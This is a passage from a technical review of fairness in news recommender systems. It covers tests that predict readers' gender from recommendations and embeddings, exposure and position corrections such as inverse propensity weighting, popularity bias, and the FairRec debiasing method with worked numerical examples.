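In a simple case, all sport stories count as one article and everything else as another. If sport comes first for 40% of men and 25% of women, the best rule is to guess "man" for sport and "woman" otherwise. This rule is right for 40% of men and 75% of women, an accuracy of 57.5%.

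Longer lists make it easier to predict a reader's group, even if the gap between groups stays the same. Suppose each of ten places in a list independently has a 40% chance of showing a sport story for men and a 25% chance for women. The best rule is to guess "man" if the list has at least four sport stories, which is right about 70% of the time. The gap in sport is still 15 percentage points. Predictability scores are therefore comparable only for lists of the same length. In real lists, the places are not independent, so accuracy rises more slowly with length.

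The auditor must also use groups of the same size or report AUC instead of accuracy, because always guessing "man" would be 85% accurate among EB-NeRD readers who stated their gender. Wu and colleagues balanced their data by dropping some of the men. With 1,744 women and as many men, the final 10% for testing would have been about 349 readers, which gives an accuracy of 70% a margin of error of about ±5 points. They report a standard deviation of only about 0.6 points over ten repetitions, much less than the 2.5 we would expect if each repetition drew new test readers. The repetitions probably reused the same test readers, in which case the standard deviation reflects variation in training but not the uncertainty from testing on so few people.

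A low score does not prove parity, because the classifier may have failed to find a pattern. Any one classifier's result is a lower limit on how well a reader's group can be predicted from the lists. An auditor also needs the category gaps, because even a high score does not show which group got less of which category.

### Predicting gender from the embedding

Researchers often run this test on the user embedding instead of the recommendations. Vassøy and colleagues compared the two approaches in the 2026 study discussed earlier, using artificial datasets and MovieLens film ratings rather than news data.

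The researchers used variational autoencoders, which compress a person's film history into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and use it to predict other films the person would like. Some versions were also designed to hide gender and age. The researchers trained a simple classifier, logistic regression, on the embeddings. They used two methods for the top 40 recommendations.

The first was a neural network that took the whole list as input. Before training, each film was given a set of numbers learned from the other films that the same people liked. This made the network less likely to memorise rare films that happened to appear in one group's lists.

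The second method, Demographic Ratio AUC, needs no neural network. Each film's ratio is the share of its past viewers who belong to the smaller demographic group. The method predicts a person's group from the median ratio of their 40 recommended films. Suppose women are the smaller group, and the medians are 0.50 and 0.30 for two women and 0.35 and 0.20 for two men. The woman has the higher median in three of the four woman–man pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

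Embeddings can reveal gender even when the recommendations do not, as happened on MovieLens. Suppose a reader's embedding has two numbers, one for interest in sport and one for gender. If the second number in every article's vector is zero, gender does not affect the dot product or the ranking, but a classifier can still read it perfectly from the reader's embedding. In other cases, gender may change the scores too little to alter the order, or may alter the order only below the top 40.

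The embedding score is an upper limit on the influence of demographics only if the system uses no other information about the reader to make recommendations. If it also uses the reader's device or removes articles the reader has already opened, it may be possible to predict gender from its lists even if not from the embedding. A weak classifier can also make the measured score lower than the true limit.

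The embedding score is not reliable for choosing between models either, because two models with the same score could produce lists that revealed different amounts about readers. On one artificial dataset, the model VAERel matched the list scores of VAEAfrl*, although its embeddings revealed more, with an AUC about 0.04 higher. On MovieLens, the comparison came out the other way. A publisher that picked the model with the more neutral embeddings could get the less neutral recommendations.

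The two measures based on recommendations also disagreed. The neural network was better at detecting large differences between groups, while the median ratio was better at detecting small ones. In simple tests where the average ratio alone should have given an AUC of about 0.6, the neural networks often did no better than guessing. Vassøy and colleagues advise using whichever method predicts best, which makes sense because each gives only a lower limit.

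The results also depend on which people are used for testing. Some earlier studies reported embeddings with an AUC of exactly 0.5 on datasets like MovieLens, whereas Vassøy and colleagues' best model reached about 0.6. They think the earlier models had mostly learned to hide the demographics of people in their training data, or that the classifiers had overfitted and were guessing on everyone else. They tested only people the recommender had not seen in training. An auditor of a news site should do the same, because the site gets new readers every day.

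Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair on the Surface?*, found a similar mismatch in language models that recommend books, films and games. They changed only the stated gender, age or race in a request and measured how much the model's internal numbers and its recommendations changed. The correlation between the two changes was rarely above 0.22. When they adjusted the internal numbers to differ less between groups, the recommendations differed more in every condition they tested.

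### How random and popularity rankings score

A good fairness measure should rate a system that ignores demographics as fair. Vassøy and colleagues checked this with two simple recommenders, one that picked films at random and one that always offered the most popular films. Both left out films the person had already seen.

Two more measures compare the groups' recommendations directly. For each film, the item ratio takes the difference between the smaller group's share of the film's recommendations and that group's share of all users. It then averages these differences across films, and the ideal result is zero. The extended Kendall–Tau measure compares the lists of the 40 films recommended most often to each group. It ranges from 1 for identical lists to −1 for lists with no film in common.

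| Ranking | Predicting the group from the list | Item ratio | Kendall–Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Passes, close to 0.5 | Fairly good | Worst possible, −1 |
| Most popular | Fails on many datasets | Very good | Very good |

Random rankings score poorly on Kendall–Tau because they spread recommendations over thousands of films. Chance then determines which 40 films each group is recommended most often, so the two lists rarely overlap. Popularity rankings score well because both groups get mostly the same few films.

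The popularity ranking fails the prediction test because it leaves out films that people have already seen, so people tend to get films that are more popular with the other group. On some artificial datasets, this lowered the Demographic Ratio AUC well below 0.5. Reversing every guess turns an AUC of 0.4 into 0.6, so the two are equally informative, and a score below 0.5 doesn't mean the ranking is especially fair.

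The item ratio can also make a fair system look unfair if each film has few recommendations, as in a small test sample. Suppose 30% of users belong to the smaller group. If a film is recommended only once, that group's share of its recommendations is either 0% or 100%, which is 30 or 70 percentage points from the target. Under random recommendation, the average difference would be 42 points with one recommendation per film and about 4 points with 100.

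Some of these results change for news. In the EB-NeRD evaluation, nobody had read any of the 250 articles, so a popularity ranking would have given everyone the same list and passed all the tests. The Demographic Ratio method needs a record of who has clicked each item, which a new article lacks. An auditor could wait for clicks or use the ratio for the article's category, but the category ratio would miss differences between articles in the same category.

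To find the scores that chance alone would produce, an auditor can shuffle the gender labels among the readers and recalculate the measure, several hundred times. This keeps the lists and the group sizes the same but breaks any link between the lists and gender. If the item ratio is 0.12 with the real labels and between 0.10 and 0.13 with shuffled labels, the result is not evidence of a gender difference, even though 0.12 is well above the ideal of zero.

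## Separating what readers want from what they were shown

A gap between women's and men's clicks may partly reflect what the site showed each group. To find out how much, an auditor needs to estimate how large the gap would have been if the site had shown both groups the same articles in the same way. The auditor can do this if the site kept good enough records of how it decided what to show.

### Selection, position and popularity

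Selection bias arises because the site chooses which articles each reader sees. Position bias arises because readers notice the top of a page more than the bottom. Popularity bias arises because sites display widely read stories more often, and because a story's popularity may lead people to open it.

D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, measured the effects of position and visible popularity in an experiment. They asked 370 people in the United States to pick one of ten headlines, shown in random order, on each of four political topics. For 204 people, they also displayed randomly assigned like and share counts. If neither position nor popularity mattered, each place in the list and each rank by likes would get about 10% of the clicks. The top place got 17.8% and the bottom place 7.8%. The headline with the most likes got 21%, and the one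 with the fewest got 7.2%.

Because the order and counts were random, better stories at the top cannot explain these differences. The effect of position varied by topic, and was not statistically significant for climate change. Participants also had to choose exactly one article, whereas someone on a real news page can ignore them all.

Ordinary logs cannot show whether popularity causes clicks or only predicts them, so the popularity baseline on EB-NeRD (AUC 0.597, against 0.610 for NRMS) was hard to interpret. Kruse and colleagues also ranked articles by how often each had appeared on readers' screens, which gave an AUC of 0.545. The newspaper's display decisions alone therefore predict some of the clicks, though the stories it displayed most may also have been the most interesting.

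### Weighting each click by the chance of display

Suppose a site shows a fashion story to 100 of its 1,000 male readers and 500 of its 1,000 female readers, and 20% of those shown it in each group click. The log then holds 20 clicks from men and 100 from women. A model trained on those totals would predict five times as much interest in the story from women as from men.

Inverse propensity weighting divides each click by the propensity, the probability that the site displayed the story to that reader. The propensity is 0.1 for men and 0.5 for women, so the corrected totals are

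$$\frac{20}{0.1}=200 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{100}{0.5}=200$$

If everyone had seen the story, we would expect about 200 clicks from each group.

To see why this works, let $R_i$ be 1 if reader $i$ would click the story on seeing it, and 0 otherwise. Let $O_i$ be 1 if the site displays it, which happens with probability $e_i$. The log records a click, $C_i$, only if both are 1, so $C_i=O_iR_i$. If the decision to display the story is unrelated to $R_i$ among readers with the same propensity, the average value of the weighted click is

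$$E\left[\frac{C_i}{e_i}\right]=\frac{E[O_i]\,R_i}{e_i}=\frac{e_i\,R_i}{e_i}=R_i$$

Adding up the weighted clicks therefore estimates how many readers would click if all of them saw the story.

In this example, an auditor could get the same answer by comparing click rates, since 20% of each group clicked after seeing the story. The weights become necessary when propensities differ within a group, as they do on any personalised site. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 women read a lot of fashion. The site shows the story to 80% of them, and 30% of those who see it click. It shows the story to only 20% of the other women, and 10% of those who see it click. The site has still shown the story to 500 women, but it now gets 130 clicks, a click rate of 26%. Individual propensities give the correct total:

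$$\frac{120}{0.8}+\frac{10}{0.2}=150+50=200$$

An auditor who used the group's average propensity of 0.5 would get 260, because the site had mostly picked women who were likely to click.

Training can use the same weights. NRMS adds up $-\log p$ over the clicked articles, and the weighted version adds up $-\frac{1}{e}\log p$, so a man's click on the fashion story counts ten times and a woman's counts twice.

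### When the weights fail

MIND and EB-NeRD do not include propensities, so researchers have to estimate them from the same logs they want to correct. If the site chose articles using information that the log lacks, such as a reader's location, the estimates can be wrong in the same way as the average propensity in the last example.

Many recommenders have no useful propensities to record. A system that always displays its ten highest-scoring articles has a propensity of 1 for those ten and 0 for everything else. If it never shows men the fashion story, it logs no clicks on it from men, and weighting cannot recover an estimate of their interest. The site has to add some randomness. If it fills the page with ten articles chosen at random from 200 on 10% of visits, even the lowest-ranked article has a propensity of $0.1\times10/200=0.005$, and a click on it during a random visit has a weight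 of 200.

Such large weights make the estimates unstable. If the propensity for men were 0.01, about ten men would see the fashion story and two would click. One click more or less would then change the estimate by 100. A common remedy is clipping, which sets a maximum weight. The table shows its effect on the original example, with 95% margins of error that assume the site decided each display independently.

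| Method | Men who would click | Women who would click |
|---|---|---|
| Raw clicks | 20 | 100 |
| Full weights (10 and 2) | 200 ± 87 | 200 ± 37 |
| Weights clipped at 5 | 100 ± 43 | 200 ± 37 |

Clipping halves the margin for men, but it also halves the estimate and brings back part of the false gender gap. It understates the interest of the groups that saw a story least often, because they have the largest weights. A fairness audit that uses clipped weights should report the result at several clipping limits.

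Doubly robust estimation combines the weights with a model's prediction, $\hat r_i$, of whether each reader would click. It starts from the predictions and corrects them with the errors observed among readers who saw the story:

$$\sum_i\left[\hat r_i+\frac{O_i}{e_i}\big(C_i-\hat r_i\big)\right]$$

Suppose the model predicts that 15% of men would click, or 150 of 1,000. Among the 100 men who saw the story, the model predicted 15 clicks and the site recorded 20. Dividing the extra 5 by the propensity of 0.1 adds 50, for a total of 200. If the model had correctly predicted 20%, the correction would be about zero and the total would be 200 even with the wrong propensity. The method needs only the prediction or the propensity to be right. If both are wrong, with a prediction of 15% and a propensity of 0.2, the total is 175, which is still closer to 200 than the 100 from weighting alone.

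### Shuffled logs and random logs

A standard model of position bias treats a click as the result of two steps. The reader notices place $k$ with probability $\theta_k$, and then clicks with probability $\gamma$, which depends on the reader and the article:

$$P(\text{click})=\theta_k\,\gamma$$

A click rate of 10% could mean that everyone noticed the article and 10% wanted it, or that half noticed it and 20% of those wanted it. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs data on comparable articles shown in different places. If a story gets a 10% click rate at the top and 5% in fifth place, with similar readers, then $\theta_5$ is half of $\theta_1$, and a click in fifth place should count twice as much as a click at the top.

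Microsoft shuffled the lists in MIND, and Ekstra Bladet shuffled those in EB-NeRD, so this comparison is impossible on either dataset. Some researchers overlook the shuffling. In *PA-TimeMF*, for example, Baizal and Savitri (2026) assumed that EB-NeRD's lists were in the order readers saw on the screen. In a sample of 16,492 browsing sessions, they found that click rates fell from 11.5% in first place to 6.5% in tenth, and they treated the decline as position bias.

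Differences in list length can produce the same decline. If 100 lists of five articles and 100 lists of ten each get one click in a random place, each of the first five places gets 20 clicks from the short lists and 10 from the long ones, a rate of 15% across the 200 lists. The last five places appear only in the long lists, so their rate is 10%. The table applies this reasoning to the numbers of lists that Baizal and Savitri report. It assumes that each list got one click and that any clicks missing from the first ten places came further down the longest lists.

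| Place in list | Reported click rate | Expected from list length alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 11.5–12.0% | 11.8% |
| 6 | 10.5% | 10.2% |
| 7 | 9.0% | 8.9% |
| 8 | 8.6% | 7.9% |
| 9 | 6.7% | 7.2% |
| 10 | 6.5% | 6.5% |

The match is close, and the reported rates do not decline over the first five places, which every list has. When Baizal and Savitri added only the position weights to their basic model, the hit rate in the top ten fell slightly, from 0.075 to 0.071. Weights with no real information about position could easily cause that drop.

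Randomised logs avoid the problem. The best-known example in news comes from Yahoo's front page, which in 2009 recorded visits where the system picked the featured story at random from a pool of about 20. Every story therefore had the same propensity for every reader, about 1 in 20. Researchers can use such a log to test a new recommender without putting it on a live site. They keep only the recorded visits where the new recommender would have picked the story that Yahoo displayed, and calculate the click rate for those visits. One million visits yield about 50,000 matches, and because the original choice was random, these are a fair sample of how readers would have responded to the new recommender.

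This method suited the contextual bandit, a recommender that sometimes shows stories whose appeal is uncertain to learn from readers' responses. According to Wu and colleagues, Li and colleagues were the first to apply contextual bandits to personalised news. Yahoo described its readers with anonymous numerical features, so an auditor cannot use the public data to compare women with men. Random displays also give readers less relevant stories, so publishers tend to randomise only a small part of their traffic.

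### Correcting for position in news models

Researchers needed private logs to correct for real screen positions. Yi and colleagues, who measured the placement effects on Microsoft News described earlier, proposed a correction in *DebiasedRec* (2021). Their model splits each click score into a preference score, based on the reader's interests and the article's content, and a bias score, based on the article's position and size. If a reader clicked because of a big picture at the top of the page, the bias score should account for that click, leaving the preference score unchanged. The split is less reliable when editors always put the strongest stories at the top, because the bias score can include some of the stories' real appeal.

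*DebiasGAN* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) allows the effect of position to differ between readers, since some people habitually skip the top of a page. It trains two linked click models, one given the true position of each candidate article and the other given a random position. A third component is trained to identify which model produced a given summary of the reader's interests, and the click models are trained to prevent this. The model given random positions should then learn interests that don't depend on position.

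Unusually, one test set came from a news website that had ranked its lists at random for a month, but the training data came from ordinary logs. The table compares AUC on these random lists with AUC on ordinary logs from a separate news app.

| Method | Ordinary logs | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| NRMS, no correction | 0.616 | 0.615 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.619 | 0.620 |
| Propensities estimated from the log | 0.619 | 0.623 |
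| DebiasGAN | 0.625 | 0.634 |

DebiasGAN's advantage over NRMS was about twice as large on the random lists as on the ordinary test log. We would expect this if the method removes position bias, because a model can score higher on an ordinary log by predicting clicks that position caused. However, the two columns come from different services, and NRMS has a different design from the other three models, so the improvement may not all come from the correction. Random order also does not remove selection bias if the site chose which articles went into each list.

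On the news app, click rates rose and fell in a repeating pattern further down the list instead of declining steadily. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the layout, which did not display the stories in a simple column. In such a layout, an article's position in the list is a poor measure of its prominence, so a publisher should also log its size and location on the screen.

### Correcting for popularity

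*PP-Rec* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2021) began with a simpler correction, replacing the number of clicks with the click rate. A story with 500 clicks from 10,000 displays ranks above one with 100 clicks from 1,000 displays by click count, but its click rate is half as high. On Microsoft News logs from October and November 2019, ranking by click count gave an AUC of 0.541. Ranking by click rate over the previous hour gave 0.657, close to the 0.663 for NRMS, even though every reader got the same ranking. The click rate corrects for how often the site displayed a story but not for where, so a story that was always at the top keeps its advantage.

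PP-Rec then uses popularity in two ways. When it summarises a reader's interests, it takes into account how popular each clicked story was. Opening a report on a president's impeachment says less about someone's tastes than opening one about a particular singer. When it ranks candidates, it adds popularity back in:

$$s=(1-\eta)\,s_m+\eta\,s_p$$

Here $s_m$ measures how well the article matches the reader's interests, and $s_p$ is the article's predicted popularity. The model sets $\eta$ for each reader, in order to rely more on popularity for people with few past clicks. PP-Rec had an AUC of 0.711 and also beat the personalised models for readers with five or fewer past clicks.

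These results show that popularity helps predict clicks, but PP-Rec may not remove its influence, because the model learns how much to discount a popular story by predicting later clicks, which popularity also affects. Its recommendations covered more new topics than those of the other models, so adding popular stories does not necessarily narrow what people read.

In *HPDM* (2025), He, Peng and colleagues tried to remove the effect of popularity. They summarized a reader's clicks on popular and unpopular articles separately, and subtracted an estimate of the clicks that popularity alone would cause. On the small version of MIND, HPDM's AUC was 0.708, compared with 0.688 for a version of NRMS that uses the language model BERT.

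They also report that existing corrections consistently improved that NRMS model, but in their own results inverse propensity weighting lowered its AUC on MIND to 0.683. The weighting may still have worked. The test clicks came from ordinary logs, and a model that had stopped relying on popularity might predict those clicks less well while matching readers' interests better.

HPDM includes a very weak form of propensity weighting. He and colleagues raise each reader's exposure share to the power of 0.1 before inverting it, so a share of 0.001 gives a weight of 2 instead of 1,000. This keeps training stable, but with weights so far from the true inverse, the argument that weighted clicks recover readers' interests no longer applies.

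Islam (2026), in *Unbiased Recommender Systems with Implicit Feedback*, describes a way to correct position bias without propensities. One model predicts an article's position in the old system's ranking from the article's recorded features. The difference between the predicted and actual positions reflects influences that those features do not explain, and a second model uses this difference as an extra input when learning from clicks. The method outperformed earlier corrections on three ranking benchmarks and a large industrial dataset, but Islam does not report a test on news. The method also needs the actual positions, so it cannot be applied to MIND or EB-NeRD.

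A live experiment gives more direct evidence about popularity. In *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*, Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues (2025) report a month-long test at the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten. One group of readers got the usual ranking, shared by all readers. For the other group, a personalised algorithm supplied 20% of each article's ranking score. The second group clicked more, scrolled less, and spread their reading over more articles, with less of it concentrated on the most popular ones. Personalisation can therefore reduce popularity bias when it replaces part of a shared ranking, although a model trained on skewed clicks can also increase that bias.

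### Choice and supply in two news apps

Some researchers have compared what people choose with what an app shows them, without trying to correct the recommender. Noh and Soroka (2025), in *Negativity Biases Online*, studied about 25,000 users of the news app SmartNews over six months. Their data covered every story in each person's feed and whether the person opened it.

The stories a reader was shown but didn't open help reveal what that reader prefers. Suppose Ana and Ben each open ten negative stories and ten others. Ana's feed had 50 negative stories and 50 others, so she opened 20% of each kind. Ben's had 25 negative stories and 75 others, so he opened 40% of the negative ones and 13% of the rest. Only Ben prefers negative news, which their clicks alone wouldn't show.

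Noh and Soroka found lasting differences between people in how strongly they favoured negative stories. The personalised feeds differed in line with people's earlier selections, which suggests that the app sustained existing preferences. However, the app may also have shaped people's habits before the study began.

The leading challenge entries recommended more negative articles to women than to men. An auditor could use EB-NeRD's sentiment labels to make a similar comparison of how often women and men opened the negative stories they saw. If both opened the same share, women's preferences would not easily explain the gap in recommendations.

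Park's audit, which traced only about one click in nine to the logged recommendation lists, also examined a third kind of record, the interests that people selected in the app. For 77% of the 698 readers with usable data, the category they opened most was among their selected interests. This agreement is weaker than it seems, because many people choose the same popular categories. When Park paired readers with other people's selections at random, the figure was still 62%.

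Reading was also much narrower than the recommendations. The largest category made up 37% of recommended articles and 69% of clicks. Part of that difference comes from the number of articles counted, because someone who opens two articles can read at most two categories, while their recommendation lists may cover ten. Park corrected for this by randomly selecting as many recommended articles for each person as that person had clicked. Before the correction, the average gap in variety between recommendations and clicks was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Afterwards, it was 0.03 for readers with at least five clicks and close to zero for those with at least ten.

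Some concentration remained among the 251 readers with the most complete records, whose top category's share was 7 percentage points higher in clicks than in an equal number of recommendations. We cannot attribute this to readers' choices alone, because about 65% of all clicks came through headline sections, which had their own mix of stories. A publisher would need to log what appeared in every part of the app to separate readers' choices from what they were shown.

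### Whether correcting exposure narrows group gaps

Correcting for exposure removes a gap between genders that unequal display created. It leaves a gap that comes from different interests, and it can reveal one that the display had hidden. In each case below, the story has 1,000 possible readers of each gender.

| | Saw the story: men / women | Raw clicks: men / women | Corrected clicks: men / women |
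|---|---|---|---|
| Equal interest, women see it more | 100 / 500 | 20 / 100 | 200 / 200 |
| Women more interested, equal display | 500 / 500 | 50 / 100 | 100 / 200 |
| Women more interested, men see it more | 500 / 250 | 50 / 50 | 100 / 200 |

In the last case, a recommender trained on raw clicks would treat the groups alike, and one trained on corrected clicks would recommend the story more to women. The correction moves recommendations closer to readers' interests but may move them further from recommendation parity. It also takes readers' present interests as given, even if past displays helped to shape them.

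Position weights do even less to change gaps between groups. If women and men see a story in the same places, the weights multiply both groups' clicks by the same amount, and the ratio between them does not change. Shared weights can also fail to correct for a difference in attention. Suppose 50% of men and 25% of women scroll far enough to notice a story, and 20% of those who notice it click, whatever their gender. From 1,000 readers of each gender, the site gets 100 clicks from men and 50 from women. Dividing both by the average chance of noticing, 0.375, gives 267 and 133, so men still appear twice as interested. Separate weights for each group would fix this, but the publisher would need to know readers' gender.

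Popularity scores tend to reflect the tastes of the larger group. Suppose 85% of a site's readers are men. One story appeals to 20% of men and 4% of women, and another appeals to 4% of men and 20% of women. The overall click rates are 17.6% and 6.4%, so a popularity ranking puts the men's favourite first for everyone. PP-Rec is designed to rely most on popularity for people with few clicks, so women who are new to the site would be the most affected. Calculating popularity within each group would avoid this, but it would bring gender directly into the ranking.

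The published tests do not establish how large these effects are in practice. The papers on PP-Rec, DebiasGAN and HPDM report accuracy but do not compare women with men or older with younger readers. In *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation*, Mansoury, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether correcting bias in the data leads to fairer results, but for items instead of readers. They adjusted ratings of books, films and local businesses to reduce the advantage of popular items with many high scores. Exposure became more even across six recommendation algorithms, with little loss of accuracy. This result does not show whether women and men get equally good recommendations.

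Among the public news datasets, IDEA is the most suitable for testing this on readers, because it records their gender and includes pages of randomly chosen articles. A researcher could train two models on the same ordinary clicks from another site, weighting the clicks for only one of them, then compare the models' gender gaps in accuracy on IDEA's random pages. The test would probably miss a small change, because IDEA has so few participants.

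## Removing demographic information from the model

A recommender trained on clicks corrected for exposure can still treat women and men differently wherever their interests differ. In 2020, Wu and colleagues introduced FairRec, which changes the model so that the user embedding used for ranking contains as little information about gender as possible. They aim for recommendation parity and measure success by how often a classifier can correctly guess a reader's gender from the recommended articles.

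An older method trains an ordinary recommender alongside an adversary, a small classifier that learns to predict gender from the user embedding. Training penalises the recommender whenever the adversary succeeds. But gender helps to predict clicks, so training on clicks keeps restoring the information that the adversary is meant to remove. FairRec addresses this by capturing that information in a separate embedding.

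### Two embeddings for each reader

FairRec reads the same click history with two user models. One produces a bias-aware embedding, $u^b$, meant to hold whatever is linked to gender. The other produces a bias-free embedding, $u^d$, meant to hold the reader's remaining interests. Training does four things together:

1. A gender predictor learns to read gender from $u^b$, which pushes gender information into that embedding.
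2. An adversary learns to read gender from $u^d$, and training adjusts the user model to make it fail.
3. A penalty keeps $u^b$ and $u^d$ at right angles to each other.
4. The model predicts clicks from the sum of the two, $u^b+u^d$.

After training, FairRec discards $u^b$ and ranks articles with $u^d$ alone. This works because a click score is a dot product, so the score from $u^b + u^d$ is the sum of the scores from each vector. Invented scores for a male reader show the effect.

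| Article | Score from $u^b$ | Score from $u^d$ | Sum, used in training | Score used for ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football transfer | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Fashion show | −0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Recipe | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

In training, the fashion story's low total score fits a click log in which men seldom click on fashion. The bias-aware part of the model accounts for that pattern, so the bias-free part does not have to learn it. FairRec drops the bias-aware part when it ranks stories, which removes the deduction and moves the fashion story from third place to second.

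### The loss

The full loss has one term for each of the four tasks:

$$L = L_R+\lambda_G L_G+\lambda_D L_D-\lambda_A L_A$$

$L_R$ is the click loss from NRMS, calculated on the summed embedding. $L_G$ and $L_A$ are each the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the gender predictor (for $L_G$) or the adversary (for $L_A$) gives to the reader's true gender. The weights $\lambda$ set how much each term counts, and Wu and colleagues set all three to 0.5. They leave out $L_G$ and $L_A$ for readers who have not stated a gender.

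The minus sign makes $L_A$ adversarial. Training adjusts the adversary to lower $L_A$ and the rest of the model to raise it. *FedAU2* (2025), which applies the method to recommenders that keep data on users' devices, describes a common way to implement this. A gradient reversal layer between the embedding and the adversary passes the embedding through unchanged, but flips the sign of the correction that training sends back to the user model.

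If the adversary gives the true gender a probability of 0.9, its loss is 0.11. At 0.5, a pure guess between two equal groups, the loss is 0.69. At 0.1 the loss rises to 2.30, but if the adversary is wrong nine times in ten, reversing its answers would usually identify gender correctly. Pushing the loss too high can therefore encode gender in the embedding in reverse. Wu and colleagues found that the lists revealed more about gender when $\lambda_A$ was either too small or too large.

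The penalty $L_D$ is the absolute cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, averaged over $U$ readers:

$$L_D=\frac{1}{U}\sum_{i=1}^{U}\left|\frac{u_i^b\cdot u_i^d}{\lVert u_i^b\rVert\,\lVert u_i^d\rVert}\right|$$

The paper's formula divides by the length of $u^d$ twice and omits the length of $u^b$. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the result would not be a cosine, and training could halve it by doubling the length of $u^d$ without changing the angle. The same team printed the version above when it reused the penalty in 2022.

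The embedding $u^d$ can still contain gender information when it is at right angles to $u^b$. Suppose every man has $u^b=(1,0)$ and $u^d=(0,1)$, and every woman has $u^b=(-1,0)$ and $u^d=(0,-1)$. The penalty is zero for everyone, yet $u^d$ reveals gender perfectly. The penalty only prevents the two embeddings from pointing the same way for a given reader, so FairRec still needs the adversary. In the paper's tests, removing any one of the gender predictor, the adversary or the penalty made gender easier to guess from the lists.

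### What FairRec achieved

The data cover 10,000 Microsoft News readers from 13 December 2018 to 12 January 2019, with the last week held back for testing. Of these readers, 2,484 men and 1,744 women had stated their gender. Wu and colleagues compared FairRec with NRMS, the plain adversary, and two other debiasing methods, gradient projection and regularisation. Gradient projection uses an adversary and also removes any part of the click training that would help to predict gender. Regularisation adds a measure of unfairness to the loss.

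| Method | Gender guessed from top article | Gender guessed from top ten | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRMS | 63.1% | 70.1% | 0.629 |
| Regularisation | 60.8% | 67.2% | Not reported |
| Plain adversary | 58.9% | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Adversary with gradient projection | 57.9% | 65.5% | Not reported |
| FairRec | 51.1% | 53.4% | 0.620 |
| Random ranking | 50.1% | 50.0% | Not reported |

FairRec removes 83% of the classifier's advantage over random ranking, compared with 17% for the plain adversary. But it is less accurate than NRMS. It puts about nine more of every 1,000 pairs of clicked and unclicked articles in the wrong order, and nDCG over the top ten falls from 0.413 to 0.402. A publisher would lose more accuracy by replacing NRMS with FairRec than by replacing it with the next best ordinary recommender in the paper, which had an AUC of 0.623.

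### How precise the gender test is

With equal numbers of men and women, the gender test used only about 349 readers. If readers are the independent units, the standard error on FairRec's 53.4% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.534\times0.466}{349}}\approx0.027$$

or 2.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% range from about 48% to 59%. FairRec's lists may contain no information about gender, or a modest amount.

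The improvement over NRMS is much larger than this uncertainty. It is 16.7 points, with a margin of about 7 even if we treat the two tests as independent. The plain adversary's improvement of 3.4 points is well within that margin, so we cannot tell from the table whether it worked at all, or which of the three older methods was best. Comparing the methods reader by reader would be more sensitive, since they were probably all tested on the same people, but the paper does not report this comparison.

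The ±0.48 that the paper reports for FairRec is a standard deviation over ten repetitions, not a margin of error. The ±0.14 for random ranking is hard to explain. With 349 test readers, each reader accounts for 0.29 points, so the number of correctly classified readers must have been almost exactly the same in all ten repetitions. Guessing should make that number vary by about nine.

One possible explanation is that Wu and colleagues counted each visit as a separate case, because they describe making the prediction from the top articles "in each session". With about 36 impressions per reader, that would give some 12,600 cases and a standard deviation of about 0.45 points, which is still three times too large. Counting this way would also not make the result more certain, because the 36 lists for each reader still describe only one person.

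Wu and colleagues also divided the log by week, so the recommender had generally trained on earlier clicks by the people it was tested on. It may have learned to hide the gender of those people in particular. FairRec builds its embeddings from click histories, which may help it generalise to new readers, but a publisher would need to test it on readers left out of training.

### Two different sets of candidate articles

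FairRec's gender score of 53.4% and AUC of 0.620 come from different rankings, so no list in the paper has both. For the gender test, the models ranked the whole catalogue of 42,255 articles. For AUC, they ranked the articles in each logged impression, which held about 29.

How well a classifier can guess a reader's gender from recommendations depends heavily on which articles the model has to choose from. When the same team later had NRMS rank 100 randomly chosen articles on the same dataset, a classifier guessed gender correctly from the top ten 56.7% of the time, compared with 70.1% when NRMS ranked the whole catalogue of 42,255 articles. The ten best matches in the whole catalogue can all be close to a reader's strongest interest, while the top ten from a random 100 have to include some weaker matches, which reveal less about the reader.

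A live page differs from both tests because the recall step chooses the candidates. If recall has already given men more sport, FairRec can reorder the articles but cannot bring back a fashion story that recall left out. The gender gap on the page could then be larger than in either test. The loss of accuracy from removing gender information is uncertain for the same reason. If a man's candidate list is already mostly sport, gender information does little to improve the ranking, so the measured loss from removing it will be small. The loss might be larger if the model ranked the full catalogue.

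### When few readers state their gender

FairRec needs gender labels to train its predictor and its adversary. In *Semi-FairVAE*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested how well FairRec works with fewer labels, using the same 10,000 readers. The table shows how often a classifier correctly guessed a reader's gender from the top five articles. For NRMS, the classifier was right 68.4% of the time.

| Labels kept | Readers with a label | Plain adversary | FairRec | Semi-FairVAE |
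|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 2,110 | 65.4% | 55.4% | 53.1% |
| 20% | About 850 | 66.9% | 59.3% | 54.5% |
| 10% | About 420 | 67.4% | 62.5% | 56.6% |

FairRec loses more than half of its benefit when it has only a tenth of the labels. Semi-FairVAE adds a network that rebuilds each reader's click history from a short summary of it and the genders predicted from the bias-aware and bias-free embeddings. If gender helps to rebuild the history, this trains the bias-aware model to recognise gender even in readers who never stated it. Another loss term pushes the gender prediction from the bias-free embedding towards fifty-fifty.

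Few of the EB-NeRD readers who disclosed their gender are women, which may be a bigger problem than the number of labels. Wu and colleagues warn that Semi-FairVAE needs extra techniques when one group is extremely small.

In the same experiments, the difference in AUC between women and men fell from 0.0094 with NRMS to 0.0041 with FairRec when half the labels were available. Overall AUC also fell, from 0.629 to 0.621. If the overall figure is roughly the average of the two groups, the gap narrowed because recommendations got worse for both, with AUC falling by about 0.010 for the better-served group and 0.005 for the other.

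The plain adversary had almost the same AUC as FairRec in these tests (0.621 with half the labels), so FairRec's advantage on the gender test did not come from giving up more accuracy.

### FairRank and the candidate article

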